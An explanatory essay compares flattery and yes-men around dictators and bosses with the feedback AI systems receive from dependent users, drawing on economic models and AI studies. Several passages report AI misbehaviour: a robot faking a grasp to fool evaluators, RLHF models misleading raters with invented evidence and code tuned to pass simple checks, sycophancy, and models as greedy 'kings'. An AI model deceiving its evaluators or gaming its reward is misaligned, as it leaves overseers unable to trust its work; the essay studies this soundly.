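# Flattery, Yes-Men and Degraded Feedback around Powerful Agents and AI Systems

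## How a powerful agent learns from the people around it

Powerful people learn much of what they know from their subordinates. A president reads reports that ministers write, a chief executive hears about a factory from its managers, and an airline captain relies on the first officer to mention a reading he has missed. These subordinates usually need something from the person they inform, such as a salary, a promotion or sometimes their own safety. They therefore have reason to soften or withhold bad news and to offer praise they do not believe. Flattery is praise or agreement given to win favour, and a yes-man is a subordinate who reports what the superior already seems to believe. Political economists, management researchers and psychologists have studied how these habits affect what leaders know.

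AI developers may face a related problem. They train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on people's judgments of the models' output, and many people now rely on these systems to do their work. A system that kept learning from people who depend on it might get the same kind of feedback as a feared or indispensable boss. Here, a *learner* is any agent, human or machine, that changes its conduct in response to feedback. Its *feedback signal* is everything that indicates how well it did, including silence and departures as well as reports, ratings and rewards.

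In December 2002, a few months before the American-led invasion of Iraq, some senior commanders of the Republican Guard decided to tell Saddam Hussein how unready his army was. Shortly before the meeting, his personal secretary told them, "You must make him happy." They lied to Saddam, as they had before. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), a two-year US military study that drew on interviews with senior Iraqi leaders and thousands of official documents, describes the episode. On 30 March 2003, when American tanks were a hundred miles south of Baghdad, Saddam's secretary was still directing the foreign minister to tell France and Russia that Iraq was winning.

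OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a much smaller case, in which a machine learned from people's judgments of its behaviour. A robot being trained to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding it. This fooled the evaluators, who were not trying to please it. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

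### The loop and its weak points

Both learners went through the same cycle:

1. The agent acts.
2. People observe what it did, or some part of it.
3. Some of them report what they observed.
4. The agent updates its beliefs or its conduct, and acts again.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) formalize a version of this for AI systems in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. At any moment the system has an internal state *z*, which can include its memories, its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the conversation so far. It receives an input *x*, produces an output *y* and gets feedback *r*, and an update rule turns these into the next *z*. The state then sets the probabilities of the system's answers to any later input, *p*(· | *z*, *x*). The formula treats true and false feedback the same way. The output *y* can also affect the next *x*, because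 people react to what the system does.

A learner can get a false picture at several points in this cycle, and Saddam's government had trouble at all of them. The first problem was who remained to report to him. A Republican Guard commander said after the war that Saddam threw out the clever men, or they learned to stay away from decisions. In 1982, at a low point in the war with Iran, Saddam asked his ministers for candid advice, and the health minister suggested that he step down until the fighting ended. Saddam had him killed, and the remaining ministers then agreed unanimously that Saddam should stay. Feedback is lost in a similar but much milder way when a customer gives up on a product without leaving a rating.

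The people who remain around a powerful agent may withhold what they know. At a military conference in December 1995, an officer named Hamdani argued that Iraq could no longer fight the Americans with heavy mechanized forces and should prepare for guerrilla war. Saddam was furious, and the speakers who had planned to make similar points changed their talks. About two days later, the Air Force was due to report that a lack of parts and training would leave it finished by the end of 1996. Instead, it reported that its capability would grow.

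Reports can also keep arriving on schedule while becoming more favourable than the facts. Saddam's units always described their morale, training and equipment as "good" or "very good", and an air defence general recalled that "One lied to the other from the first lieutenant up". Saddam had once visited units and talked with soldiers, according to his secretary, but he later relied on written reports and lost this way of checking them. Fear was only part of the cause, because Saddam also gave money and new cars to people who promoted doubtful wonder weapons. The head of the state arms commission complained that this encouraged badly paid professors to exaggerate their results.

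A sincere report can still be worthless if the reporter's judgment is no longer independent. In April 2003 Iraq's information minister denied that American forces had entered Baghdad, and many Iraqis believed him. A Ba'ath party militia commander who met an American tank in the centre of the city later said he hadn't known any were nearby. If asked an hour earlier, he would have sincerely said there were none.

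The agent may also have changed the standard by which people judge it. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam corrected his generals' assessments and declared the war a victory. Kevin Woods, the project's leader, told reporters that Saddam considered standing up to 33 nations a great victory in itself (Donna Miles, *New Report Provides Insights into Saddam Hussein Regime*, 2006). After that, an officer who reported that Iraq had won was correct by the official definition.

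The Joint Center for Operational Analysis doubts that accurate information would have prevented disaster, because Saddam trusted his own intuition, which often came to him in dreams. In September 1990 his army chief of staff told him plainly that Iraq would lose a war with the United States. Saddam ended the meeting before the general had finished and later dismissed him. The last step of the cycle, updating, therefore failed too, so the Iraqi case cannot show how much of the harm came from filtered information and how much from Saddam's failure to update. The witnesses were also officials of a defeated regime, with strong reasons to blame its leader. The case helps show how each fault works, but the regime was too extreme to show how common these faults are elsewhere.

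### How language models get feedback

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text. They then adjust it using human judgments, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People, many of them paid, rate the model's answers, typically by choosing the better of two. Asking people about every answer would cost too much, so the developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the ratings. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

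*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities. *R\** is what the developers want, such as a correct answer, as experts with no time limit would judge it. *R*-human is what ordinary evaluators in a hurry approve. *R*-train is the score that training uses. The model's weights respond only to *R*-train, which has the same weaknesses as the ratings behind it. A model can therefore earn a high score in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking.

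Wen and colleagues tested how far human approval of a model's work can diverge from its correctness. They used two small open models, each with seven billion weights. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote Python programs. They recruited 35 experienced readers for the first task and 10 students of computing or electronics for the second. These evaluators judged work the models had produced before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the students ten minutes for each program, and both groups earned more for correct verdicts. After RLHF, correctness barely rose in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose and the evaluators made more mistakes.

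| Task | What the training reward imitated | Rise in human approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on a passage | General preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions on a passage | Verdicts on answers to this kind of question | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

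In the middle row, the evaluators did worse than chance. Wen and colleagues concluded from the evaluators' comments that the trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple checks people tend to run.

One could object that a reward for passing two easy tests invites this result, but the reward resembled human evaluation in a pilot study. Evaluators there wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, and the reward agreed with human verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) nearly as well as the humans agreed with one another (0.63). Haste among the original raters doesn't explain everything either, because the people whose verdicts produced the middle row had no time limit. The size of the effect may well differ in the far larger models of 2026, but the experiment shows that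 a learner's feedback can degrade even when the people giving it are independent, alert and paid to be right.

AI developers get feedback from paid raters and from users, who pick the better of two answers on a public comparison site, press a thumbs-up button, correct a mistake or complain. Some companies train on users' reactions quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor can release a newly trained version of its coding model every five hours. Updates are usually much slower, because most training happens in large blocks before release. The weights are then frozen, so they stay the same however many people use the model. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026). To make a lasting change, developers have to gather new data and train again,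 mixing in old data so that the model keeps its earlier abilities.

### What a system can learn after release

Frozen weights do not rule out learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels by where the change is stored:

- In-context learning lasts for one session. A chatbot that has read a user's earlier messages answers the next one differently, and the effect disappears when the session ends.
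- Storage-based learning uses an external store, such as the memory feature of a chatbot or a file of notes that an agent keeps for itself. The system can consult it in later sessions.
- Parameter-based learning changes the system itself after release, usually its weights, in response to what it meets in use.

They call a system frozen only if it has none of the three, so a chatbot with a memory is not frozen, even though its weights are.

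In late 2026 the first two levels were ordinary features of commercial products. Memory can also carry real feedback. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave frozen models a store of written rules distilled from verdicts on their past work and from users' corrections. The models improved as the store filled, and each also did better when it read the store the other had built. The three work for The Memory Company, so they have an interest in the result. Everyday practice seems to lag behind. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes deployed systems that are often no better on day 500 than on day one.

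Changing the weights was still mainly a research subject, with some commercial exceptions. The start-up Trajectory sells a platform that retrains openly available models on feedback from their use, and Inc. Russia lists the legal AI company Harvey and the finance company Rogo among its clients. In November 2026 researchers from six American universities posted a preprint about a model that edited some of its own 27 billion weights, which at best raised its score on held-out maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication, and each session restarted from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The feedback in that experiment came from graded maths problems rather than from people. Press reports up to that month do not appear to describe any leading laboratory continuously updating a general-purpose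 model's weights from public use, though a company could do this without announcing it.

The level at which a system learns determines how far bad feedback spreads. One user's misplaced praise affects that user if it is stored in a private memory, but it affects everyone if it enters a shared store or shared weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that the weights also hold the model's safety training. This is one reason Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to follow such systems over time instead of testing them once at release.

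Their definition excludes new versions released by a developer, because these do not adapt continuously and on their own. That is sensible for judging how to test a product, but it excludes too much for the question of flattery. A developer that collects users' ratings in spring and trains the next version on them in autumn has created the same feedback loop, only slower, and the users who gave those ratings may have come to depend on the old version in the meantime. The learner in that case is the developer together with its series of models.

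### Two directions of flattery

A person and an AI system can each flatter the other. Researchers call it sycophancy when a chatbot agrees with its user against the evidence or praises weak work, which leaves the user misinformed. A person can also praise an AI system, judge it leniently or defer to it, which leaves the system or its developer misinformed. Saddam's generals fit this second pattern, with Saddam in the position of the AI system.

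A model flattering people and people going easy on a model are easy to confuse because both can raise the model's ratings. Wen and colleagues list sycophantic answers, along with assertive and long-winded ones, among the flawed responses that people tend to approve. If a rater gives a flattering answer a high score, training strengthens the flattery, even though the rater wanted nothing from the model. Another rater might give the same score because the system is usually right and checking is tedious. A third might know that the answer is poor but hide this because their employer has committed heavily to the tool. A developer who sees only the score cannot tell these raters apart. Better checking tools would help the first rater and perhaps the second, but not the third, who already knows the answer is poor.

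RLHF also puts a model in the position of both the Iraqi professors and Saddam. Like the professors with their wonder weapons, the model is rewarded for impressing a judge who cannot easily check its work. Its information about its own performance, like Saddam's, is limited to what its judges are willing and able to give.

### The central question

Will an AI system that keeps learning from people who rely on it receive a worse signal as its influence grows? There are four main answers, some of which are compatible.

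- Any powerful learner is exposed, because people who need something from it will shade what they tell it, whether it is a ruler or a machine.
- AI systems are exempt, because people do not fear a machine's anger or court its favour as they do a superior's.
- A learning system spoils its own feedback even if nobody flatters it, because its output changes the people and the circumstances from which it learns.
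- Good design can keep feedback honest, as airlines tried to do when they trained captains to invite challenge and junior crew to offer it.

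## The view that dependence corrupts feedback for any powerful learner

Rulers worried about corrupted feedback long before anyone built a learning machine. In the early sixteenth century, Niccolò Machiavelli devoted a chapter of *The Prince*, his handbook for rulers, to flatterers at court. He thought people struggle to resist flattery because they think too well of their own affairs and judge them poorly. He argued that a prince can protect himself only by letting people know that the truth does not offend him. But if everyone may tell him the truth, they lose respect for him, so he gives up some authority to get information.

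Machiavelli recommended a compromise in which the prince chooses a few wise advisers and lets only them speak freely, and only on the matters he raises. He should question them about everything, decide for himself, and show each of them that speaking more frankly wins more favour. If he learns that someone has kept the truth from him, he should show his anger. Machiavelli thought this pressure was essential because men "will always prove untrue to you unless they are kept honest by constraint".

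A prince can punish a lie only after he finds out about it. Machiavelli more or less conceded this when he wrote that a prince who is not wise himself will never take good advice, unless he happens to hand everything to one very prudent man, who would soon take the state from him. On this account, a court is most useful to a ruler who could have governed fairly well without it.

### The dictator's dilemma

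The economist Ronald Wintrobe built a theory of dictatorship on a similar problem. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe, 1998) argues that a dictator, despite his power, cannot use threats or money to find out whether his subjects worship him sincerely. Its example is the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent Nero every prize they had for the lyre, and he received their delegates first each day and invited them to dinner, where some begged him to sing. He decided that only the Greeks really listened to music. The delegates may have feared him too, but they had enough to gain from his favour to behave as they did without fear.

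Fear makes the problem grow with power. The more a ruler threatens his subjects, the less they dare to say anything that might displease him, so he knows less about what they think and has more reason to feel insecure. This is the dictator's dilemma, which Wintrobe (2001) describes as every dictator's insecurity about how much support he really has. Wintrobe argues that dictators therefore cannot rely on repression alone.

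Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, turned this reasoning into a formal model. A ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition can see which. Both see a public signal, such as a cheering crowd. People always cheer a popular ruler. They cheer an unpopular one with probability *q*, which rises as the regime becomes more repressive. If *p* is the chance that the ruler is popular before anyone cheers, the chance after the cheering is

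*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

Suppose *p*, the chance that the ruler is popular before we see the crowd, is 40%. If one in ten unpopular rulers would get a cheering crowd, the cheers raise that chance to 87%. If half would, the cheers raise it to 57%. In a regime so harsh that nine in ten would, the cheers raise it only to 43%, so the ruler learns almost nothing from them.

The ruler then either mobilizes his security forces, which is costly but safe, or trusts the crowd. In a mild regime he can trust it. In a very repressive one he ignores the cheering and mobilizes anyway, which costs him little because the forces are already on the payroll. If he was unlikely to be popular in the first place, there can also be a range in between where he gambles that the support is real and sometimes loses, as Nicolae Ceauşescu did in Romania in 1989. So more power does not always make a dictator less secure.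 Gehlbach and colleagues also show that partly competitive elections can ease the dilemma by revealing some discontent in a controlled way.

More repression always makes praise less informative in the model, but this is an assumption that the model does not test. Gehlbach and colleagues consider it reasonable and note that many scholars of autocracy would treat it as an axiom. Their ruler also knows how much his subjects exaggerate and discounts their praise accordingly, so he ends up ignorant but not deceived. A ruler who took the praise at face value would do worse.

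### Why a boss gets yes-men without wanting them

Dictators are an extreme case, and most people who depend on someone more powerful do not fear for their lives. A more general version of the argument comes from labour economics. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have an incentive to conform to a supervisor's opinion whenever the firm pays them according to the supervisor's subjective judgment. The supervisor in this theory has no need of vanity or a temper. The economist Robin Hanson sets out the basic model in his blog post *Why Yes Men*, and it runs as follows:

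1. A boss needs to know some number *X*, such as the best setting for a design. A worker can study the question and form an estimate. The harder he works, the smaller his error.
2. The boss wants to reward hard work. He also has an estimate of his own, which is rougher than the one a diligent worker could produce.
3. Nobody will ever learn the true value of *X*. The boss can therefore check the worker's report only against his own estimate, and he pays more the closer the two are. This does reward effort, because a careful worker lands nearer the truth and so, on average, nearer the boss.
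4. The worker gets some idea of what the boss thinks. His pay depends on matching the boss, so he has a reason to shift his report in that direction.

An invented example shows how strong this pull can be. The worker's own estimate of *X* is 10, and he has picked up a hint that the boss's is 16. The error variance, or average squared error, is 4 for the worker's estimate, 4 for the boss's, and 2 for the hint as a guide to the boss's estimate. The three errors are independent, and the worker has no other information about *X*. He wants to predict the boss's estimate. His own estimate differs from the boss's because of both their errors, so its variance as a predictor is 4 + 4 = 8, compared with 2 for the hint. The best prediction weights each figure in proportion to the inverse of its variance, which gives 0.2 to the worker's estimate and 0.8 to the hint. He reports 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 16 = 14.8.

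| | Worker reports his own estimate | Worker leans on the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 10 | 14.8 |
| Average squared gap between the report and the boss's estimate | 8 | 1.6 |
| How much wider that gap is for a careless worker (error variance 12) | 8 | 0.2 |
| Error variance of the boss's best guess at *X* after the report | 2 | 3.6 |

Relying on the hint cuts the expected gap between the worker's report and the boss's estimate by four-fifths, so it pays very well. It also leaves workers little reason to put in effort. Among workers who report honestly, careless ones miss the boss's estimate by much more than careful ones, but when both use a good hint, the careless do almost as well. The pay scheme was meant to encourage effort, but it now mostly rewards knowing what the boss thinks.

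The boss loses most of the value of the report. If his estimate is 16 and he takes the 14.8 as the worker's independent view, he averages the two and settles on 15.4, when an honest report of 10 would have brought him to 13. A shrewder boss who knows how much the worker leans can try to work backwards from the report, but he has to divide by the small weight of 0.2 that the worker puts on their own view, which multiplies the error in the hint by four and its variance by sixteen. The boss's estimate alone has an error variance of 4. An honest report would halve it, but the leaning report lowers it only to 3.6, even for the shrewder boss.

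Some of the worker's shift towards the boss is reasonable. The boss's view is evidence about *X*, and a worker who wanted to give the best estimate from everything he knew would say 12.4. *Yes-Men and No-Men* (Kim and Ryu, 2003) starts from this kind of deference, in which a person told to do something cannot ignore the information in the instruction, even when his own evidence points the other way. A boss who already has his own estimate would still rather hear the 10, because combining the 12.4 with his estimate would count his opinion twice.

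A firm can remove the incentive by paying the same whatever the worker reports. The worker then gains nothing by moving from 10 to 14.8, but he also gains nothing from careful work. Prendergast shows that a firm may still prefer to give up incentive pay so that its workers have reason to be honest. He also finds that the urge to conform is likely to make firms centralize more of their decisions. The organizational theory in *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025) attributes the yes-man's behavior to a badly designed incentive, not a special flaw of character. Replacing him with someone braver would not help for long, because the newcomer would face the same pay scheme.

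Other economists have found limits to this result. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that an optimally designed contract can get the worker both to make an effort and to report truthfully. The trade-off is therefore avoidable in principle, but real bosses may not write such contracts. Kim and Ryu also explain why some workers defy the boss instead of conforming. If only the worker knows how accurate his information is, he may disagree with the boss to suggest that it is very good. An organization can therefore contain both yes-men and "no-men", and the no-men are not necessarily reporting honestly either.

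Hanson accepts the theory's basic insight but thinks it misses something about how real bosses behave. In the model, a boss should hide his opinion until the last moment, since a worker who knows it has no reason to study the problem. But real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. Hanson suggests they do this because they have bosses of their own, who will think less of a manager whose staff disagree with him. Even chief executives have investors, customers and suppliers to impress. If so, the pressure to agree can run through a whole hierarchy, including people with little power.

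### Whether hard evidence keeps a leader informed

Prendergast's result depends heavily on the third step, in which nobody ever learns the truth. If the boss could check the reports against the real *X* a month later, he could pay for accuracy directly. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments* (2007), Nyman and Cummins model employees who compete for promotion and use private information to make an investment decision. When the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little information arrives afterwards, employees make decisions that agree too much with his preconceptions. The supervisor still mostly holds his original opinion when he judges the decision, so the employee who shared it looks best. Nyman and Cummins suggest several remedies, such as having a committee judge employees so that no single supervisor's opinion counts for so much.

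Their condition does not include power itself, which also changes what the general view can claim. A department head with strong opinions about something nobody can measure should have more yes-men than a president whose decisions produce clear results within weeks. Power matters if it gives people more to gain or lose from the leader's opinion, makes the leader surer of himself, or keeps later evidence away from him.

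In 2025 John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, described how that might happen to a successful leader in his post *Before LLM Psychosis, There Was Yes-Man Psychosis*. "LLM psychosis" is a popular name for what happens when a chatbot praises a user's every idea until the user loses touch with reality. Wentworth thinks chief executives and presidents have long been at risk of something similar, because over the years they tend to keep the people who agree with them. This can happen even if every remaining adviser is sincere. He borrows a term from John Boyd, an American air force colonel and strategist, who called an organization "dead" once it could no longer observe its surroundings and adjust to them. Such an organization can last long in a stable niche and then collapse when conditions change. Wentworth offers this as the usual life cycle of large organizations, but he supports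 it with only a few examples, chiefly Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine, and a commenter pointed out that Putin may well still consider the invasion a success.

Another commenter, james oofou, objected that hard data on profit, growth and market share keep chief executives in touch with reality. The economist Walter Block had made much the same argument against Prendergast in *Comment on Canice Prendergast’s A Theory of ‘Yes Men’* (2001). He argued that a firm full of yes-men loses money and tends to go bankrupt, while a government faces no such automatic correction, so the real problem lies in government. This objection is serious, and it fits what Nyman and Cummins found about later information.

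It probably weakens the view but does not defeat it. Profit is a slow signal and does not show which report was wrong. Someone also has to compile the other figures, and Wentworth imagines a chief executive surrounded by charts that are optimistic, coherent and basically false. A reply to james oofou added that dictators can make the world fit their beliefs, because powerful people around them guess what they want and build it for show. Boards of directors are supposed to check chief executives but sometimes come under their influence. The commenter who raised this still concluded that being fireable partly solves the problem.

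### What the argument needs in order to apply to AI

People who compare AI to a royal court usually cast the machine as the courtier. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) likens the incentives of reinforcement learning from human feedback to those at the court of the late Qin, China's first imperial dynasty. If a policymaker asks about a strategy he already favours, the system may suppress the evidence against it and return a confirmation that looks objective. Wentworth makes the same comparison, with the chatbot as the yes-man.

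Some of the comments on Wentworth's post come a little closer to describing a machine that receives flattery. One writer asked whether language models talking to each other might "yes-man each other" into strange beliefs. Another complained that coding assistants overpraise whatever they review, and that these errors pile up when the assistants work unsupervised. In these examples an AI system does get inflated feedback, but the judge is another AI system that has nothing to gain from flattering it.

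The full argument, with an AI system in the ruler's position and people who depend on it as the court, has to be assembled from the economists' premises. It needs four of them:

1. The people who judge the system want something that it controls, and they expect their judgment to affect whether they get it.
2. They can guess which judgment will serve them best.
3. No independent evidence arrives in time to show whether their judgment was right.
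4. The system, or the developer who trains it, changes in response to these judgments and does not fully correct for the motives behind them.

The second premise is the easiest to satisfy. Prendergast's worker has to guess the boss's opinion from a hint. If the hint in the example had no error, the worker would rely on it entirely and report 16, so a boss who states his view first learns nothing useful from the report. A chatbot being rated is always in that boss's position, because the person rating it has already seen its answer.

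The fourth is plausible too. The dictator in the model of Gehlbach and colleagues knows how often unhappy people cheer and discounts the cheers by the right amount. A reward model makes no such correction, and to discount the ratings of people with a stake in the result, developers would have to know who those people are.

Some tasks provide independent evidence of whether an answer is good. Tests can show that a program fails, and a checker can verify a mathematical proof. Business strategy, legal drafting and personal advice often can't be tested this way, or can be tested only years later. Commercial success is a weaker check for an AI developer than Block's argument implies, because people keep paying for a tool they can't do without, even if they think its latest answers are poor.

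The first premise mostly does not hold for ordinary chatbots. Users risk nothing by pressing thumbs-down, and paid raters get their wages from a company that the model does not control. The premise would hold for an AI system that assigned shifts, scored job applicants or decided whose requests to handle first, if the people under it also supplied its feedback. Such a system could encourage flattery without enjoying praise. The boss in Prendergast's model gets yes-men because he pays for agreement, and a program that ranked its human reviewers by how often they agreed with it would create the same incentive. Relying on a system may also be enough to distort feedback, even if the system has no such control. Someone whose work depends on a particular model might rate it generously so that the developer keeps it running, although in that case the developer decides the outcome and receives the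 false signal.

Even if all four premises hold, feedback need not get worse as the system's influence grows. It would get worse if greater influence gave people more to lose by criticizing the system, or left fewer people and records outside its reach to contradict it. In Wintrobe's model, subjects say less as the threat to them increases. The economic models do not settle whether people would ever guard their words this way around a machine, which is a psychological question.

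## The view that AI systems are exempt

The economists attribute the problem to the people who report to a leader. A common alternative explanation is that leaders grow vain, touchy and sure of themselves as their power increases. If that is the main cause, a machine without vanity or a temper might never have the problem, and some features of today's AI systems make them even harder to sway with flattery.

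### Corruption by power as a human adaptation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, gave an evolutionary explanation for the idea in 2008. Among our ancestors, he reasoned, a man who used power to take more wives and feed his own children better left more descendants. He would have found few followers if he had announced this plan, and people are not perfect liars. Evolution could therefore have favoured people who sincerely believed that the current chief was corrupt and that they would do better, and who enjoyed power once they had it, without ever having planned to abuse it.

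In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky concluded that people run on "corrupted hardware", so a person's feeling that it would be right to seize power is poor evidence that it would be. He therefore recommended a rule against cheating to seize power, even for the good of the tribe. He wrote that if a "Friendly AI", meaning one designed to have good goals, were corrupted by power, it would be like its "starting to bleed red blood". The tendency depends on particular brain circuits that evolved in humans, and he saw no reason for them to appear in a program by themselves.

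The evolutionary story is a conjecture. Yudkowsky himself noted that hunter-gatherer bands tend to be fairly egalitarian, so natural selection would have had few powerful chiefs to act on. Ordinary learning could produce the same behaviour without a special adaptation. An official who takes a bribe and enjoys the money becomes more likely to take another, and reinforcement learning changes an AI system in much the same way.

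Today's language models also differ from the AI Yudkowsky had in mind because they learn from huge amounts of human writing, including a great deal about kings and bosses. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested how eleven of these models behave with unequal power. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Each copy earns a third of a dollar for every dollar it takes and a quarter of a dollar for every dollar left in the pool. If at least $12 remains, it doubles before the next round, up to $120. Otherwise the pool is gone for good. In the equal version, each copy can take up to $30 a round. In another version, three "peasants" choose first, and a "king" can then take everything left.

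Five of the six models in Borah's main results kept the pool alive to the end in every run of the equal game. With a king, only two of all eleven models did. When GPT-4o-mini played the king, it took about 96% of what the peasants had left, and the group earned $42 in total, compared with $1,032 in the equal game. An equal share of $1,032 is $258, so even the king did much worse than an ordinary member had done before. A selfish but competent king would have waited until the last round to take a large share, as the king did in the runs Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3 where the pool survived. Most models could calculate how the pool regrows and, when asked directly, chose the sustainable strategy at least 92% of the time. They may have been imitating kings in human stories. However, there were only five runs per setting, and the game measures greed, not what a leader learns from others.

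Language models may also show some of the deference that people show to superiors. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, gave six models paired roles such as school principal and teacher. In all six, persuasion succeeded more often when the persuader had the higher status, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points. All six also complied with unsafe requests slightly more often when a superior made them. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from 6.1% to 9.8%. The differences are small, and the outcomes were judged by another model, GPT-5, which agreed with human annotators about four times in five. Still, the differences are all in the same direction as in people. If a system gets its feedback from AI agents in junior roles, that feedback might be somewhat deferential.

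Even a system with none of these human traits would still follow a bad signal. In a common version of RLHF, developers maximize the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best solution is

*p*new(*y*) ∝ *p*old(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

where *r*(*y*) is the reward for answer *y* and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a candid answer or an agreeable one, and the two are equally good, but raters add 0.5 to the score of the agreeable one. If β is 0.25, the odds of the agreeable answer rise by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, and the model gives it 88% of the time. If developers loosen the penalty to 0.1, the figure is 99%. Nothing in the calculation stands for vanity.

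The same formula also shows an advantage over a human ruler. If raters add the same bonus to every answer, the bonus cancels out and the model does not change. Praise misleads this kind of learner only if it favours some answers over others or hides the difference between good and bad ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) discusses studies in which some kinds of sycophancy grew after RLHF, possibly because people's preferences favoured agreement. It notes that most of the evidence is observational, so it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training method or both caused the increase.

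### Whether power changes people or attracts them

Power may also change people less than it seems to. In *Does power corrupt?*, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues that it is easy to confuse power corrupting people with corrupt people gaining power. She thinks Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, is an example of the latter, because he was the same man before and after he made his billions. People at the top tend to have wanted power very badly and to have given up norms, comfort and happiness to get it. If power corrupts, a good person should avoid it, but if it mainly attracts the corrupt, a good person should seek it to balance them out. Cotra leans towards the view that power mainly attracts the corrupt, though she thinks it is hard to tell.

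One of her readers replied that selection can also be a reason for caution, because people do not know themselves perfectly. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that they would use power for evil. If the bad version of them is much more likely to gain power, that chance might be 30 to 50% once they have it. By Bayes' rule, those figures imply that the bad version is roughly four to nine times as likely to gain power.

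AI systems can have this problem even though they do not fight their way to power, because developers and customers choose among them and tend to keep the ones they like. If people who depend on a system judge it leniently, a weak version can survive that selection without any single model changing.

Cotra's argument is also about character, and she grants that power can make a person's information less reliable. As people become more powerful, others want things from them and try to stay in their favor, which she says can "screw up your epistemics", or grasp of what is true. That would happen to good leaders as well as bad ones. If power mostly doesn't change character, false reports from people who depend on them become one of the main ways it can harm well-meaning leaders, and a machine with good goals could receive false reports too.

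### Frozen weights

The simplest argument for exemption is that praise cannot change a model whose weights do not change. Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) compares language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep old memories but cannot form new ones. These patients can still improve at skills such as tracing a shape in a mirror, so a frozen model changes even less than they do. Unlike Saddam Hussein, who had been flattered for decades by 2003, a frozen model is in the same state when it encounters its millionth flatterer as when it encountered its first. Developers value this stability for other reasons. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI models at the company, says that static weights are a basis for trust, because "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." He warns that a model that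 kept learning could behave differently for different users.

This protection lasts only until the developer trains the next version on users' reactions, and a memory feature can bypass it sooner. If a user praises a poor method and the system records that it worked, the note can affect later sessions even though the weights have not changed.

One of Knoche's main examples of a model whose weights change in use is Titans, a Google design with a memory module that adjusts its own weights when it receives surprising input. The largest version had only 760 million weights. Updating weights separately for each user would also be expensive, because companies save money by serving many users from one set. Knoche therefore expects companies to start with updates computed offline and shared among many users, which would also spread the effects of any bad feedback. Transformer reports that the Anthropic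 researcher Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026, a forecast that now looks too early for learning in the weights.

Developers may never need such updates. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, describes AI laboratories as throwing away their most valuable data, but it also sets out the opposite case, that a model could learn a job without changing its weights if it could hold six months of work in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. Even then, AI systems would not be exempt, because the window would also contain six months of their users' misplaced praise.

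*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) describes the control over training that developers would lose if systems kept learning after release. While a company trains a model, it can choose the tasks, drop those that reward bad habits and add material that teaches good ones. A system that did most of its learning on the job would learn from whatever the job rewarded. The post compares this with people at work. Those paid by the billable hour can become less honest about their time, sales staff often get better at manipulating others, and people rewarded for engagement may drift towards attention-grabbing content over true content. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing.

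In these examples, the rewards accurately report what the employer or customer wanted, and nobody flatters the learner. The examples are evidence that a system which learns in use adopts the standards of whoever rewards it. If those people had reasons to slant their feedback, the system would learn from the slanted feedback in the same way.

Developers would also lose what the post calls the last-mover advantage. Their safety training and tests now come after nearly everything else that shapes a model, so users get much the same model that the developers tested. If models kept learning after release, users would influence them last. Testers would struggle to recreate a memory built up over months from chains of events in real use, and regular audits of deployed systems would be expensive. The post also notes that someone with bad intentions could feed a system harmful examples one at a time,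 which a filter would catch less easily than a whole dataset submitted at once. Sincere but lenient ratings would probably be even harder to catch, since no single one looks wrong.

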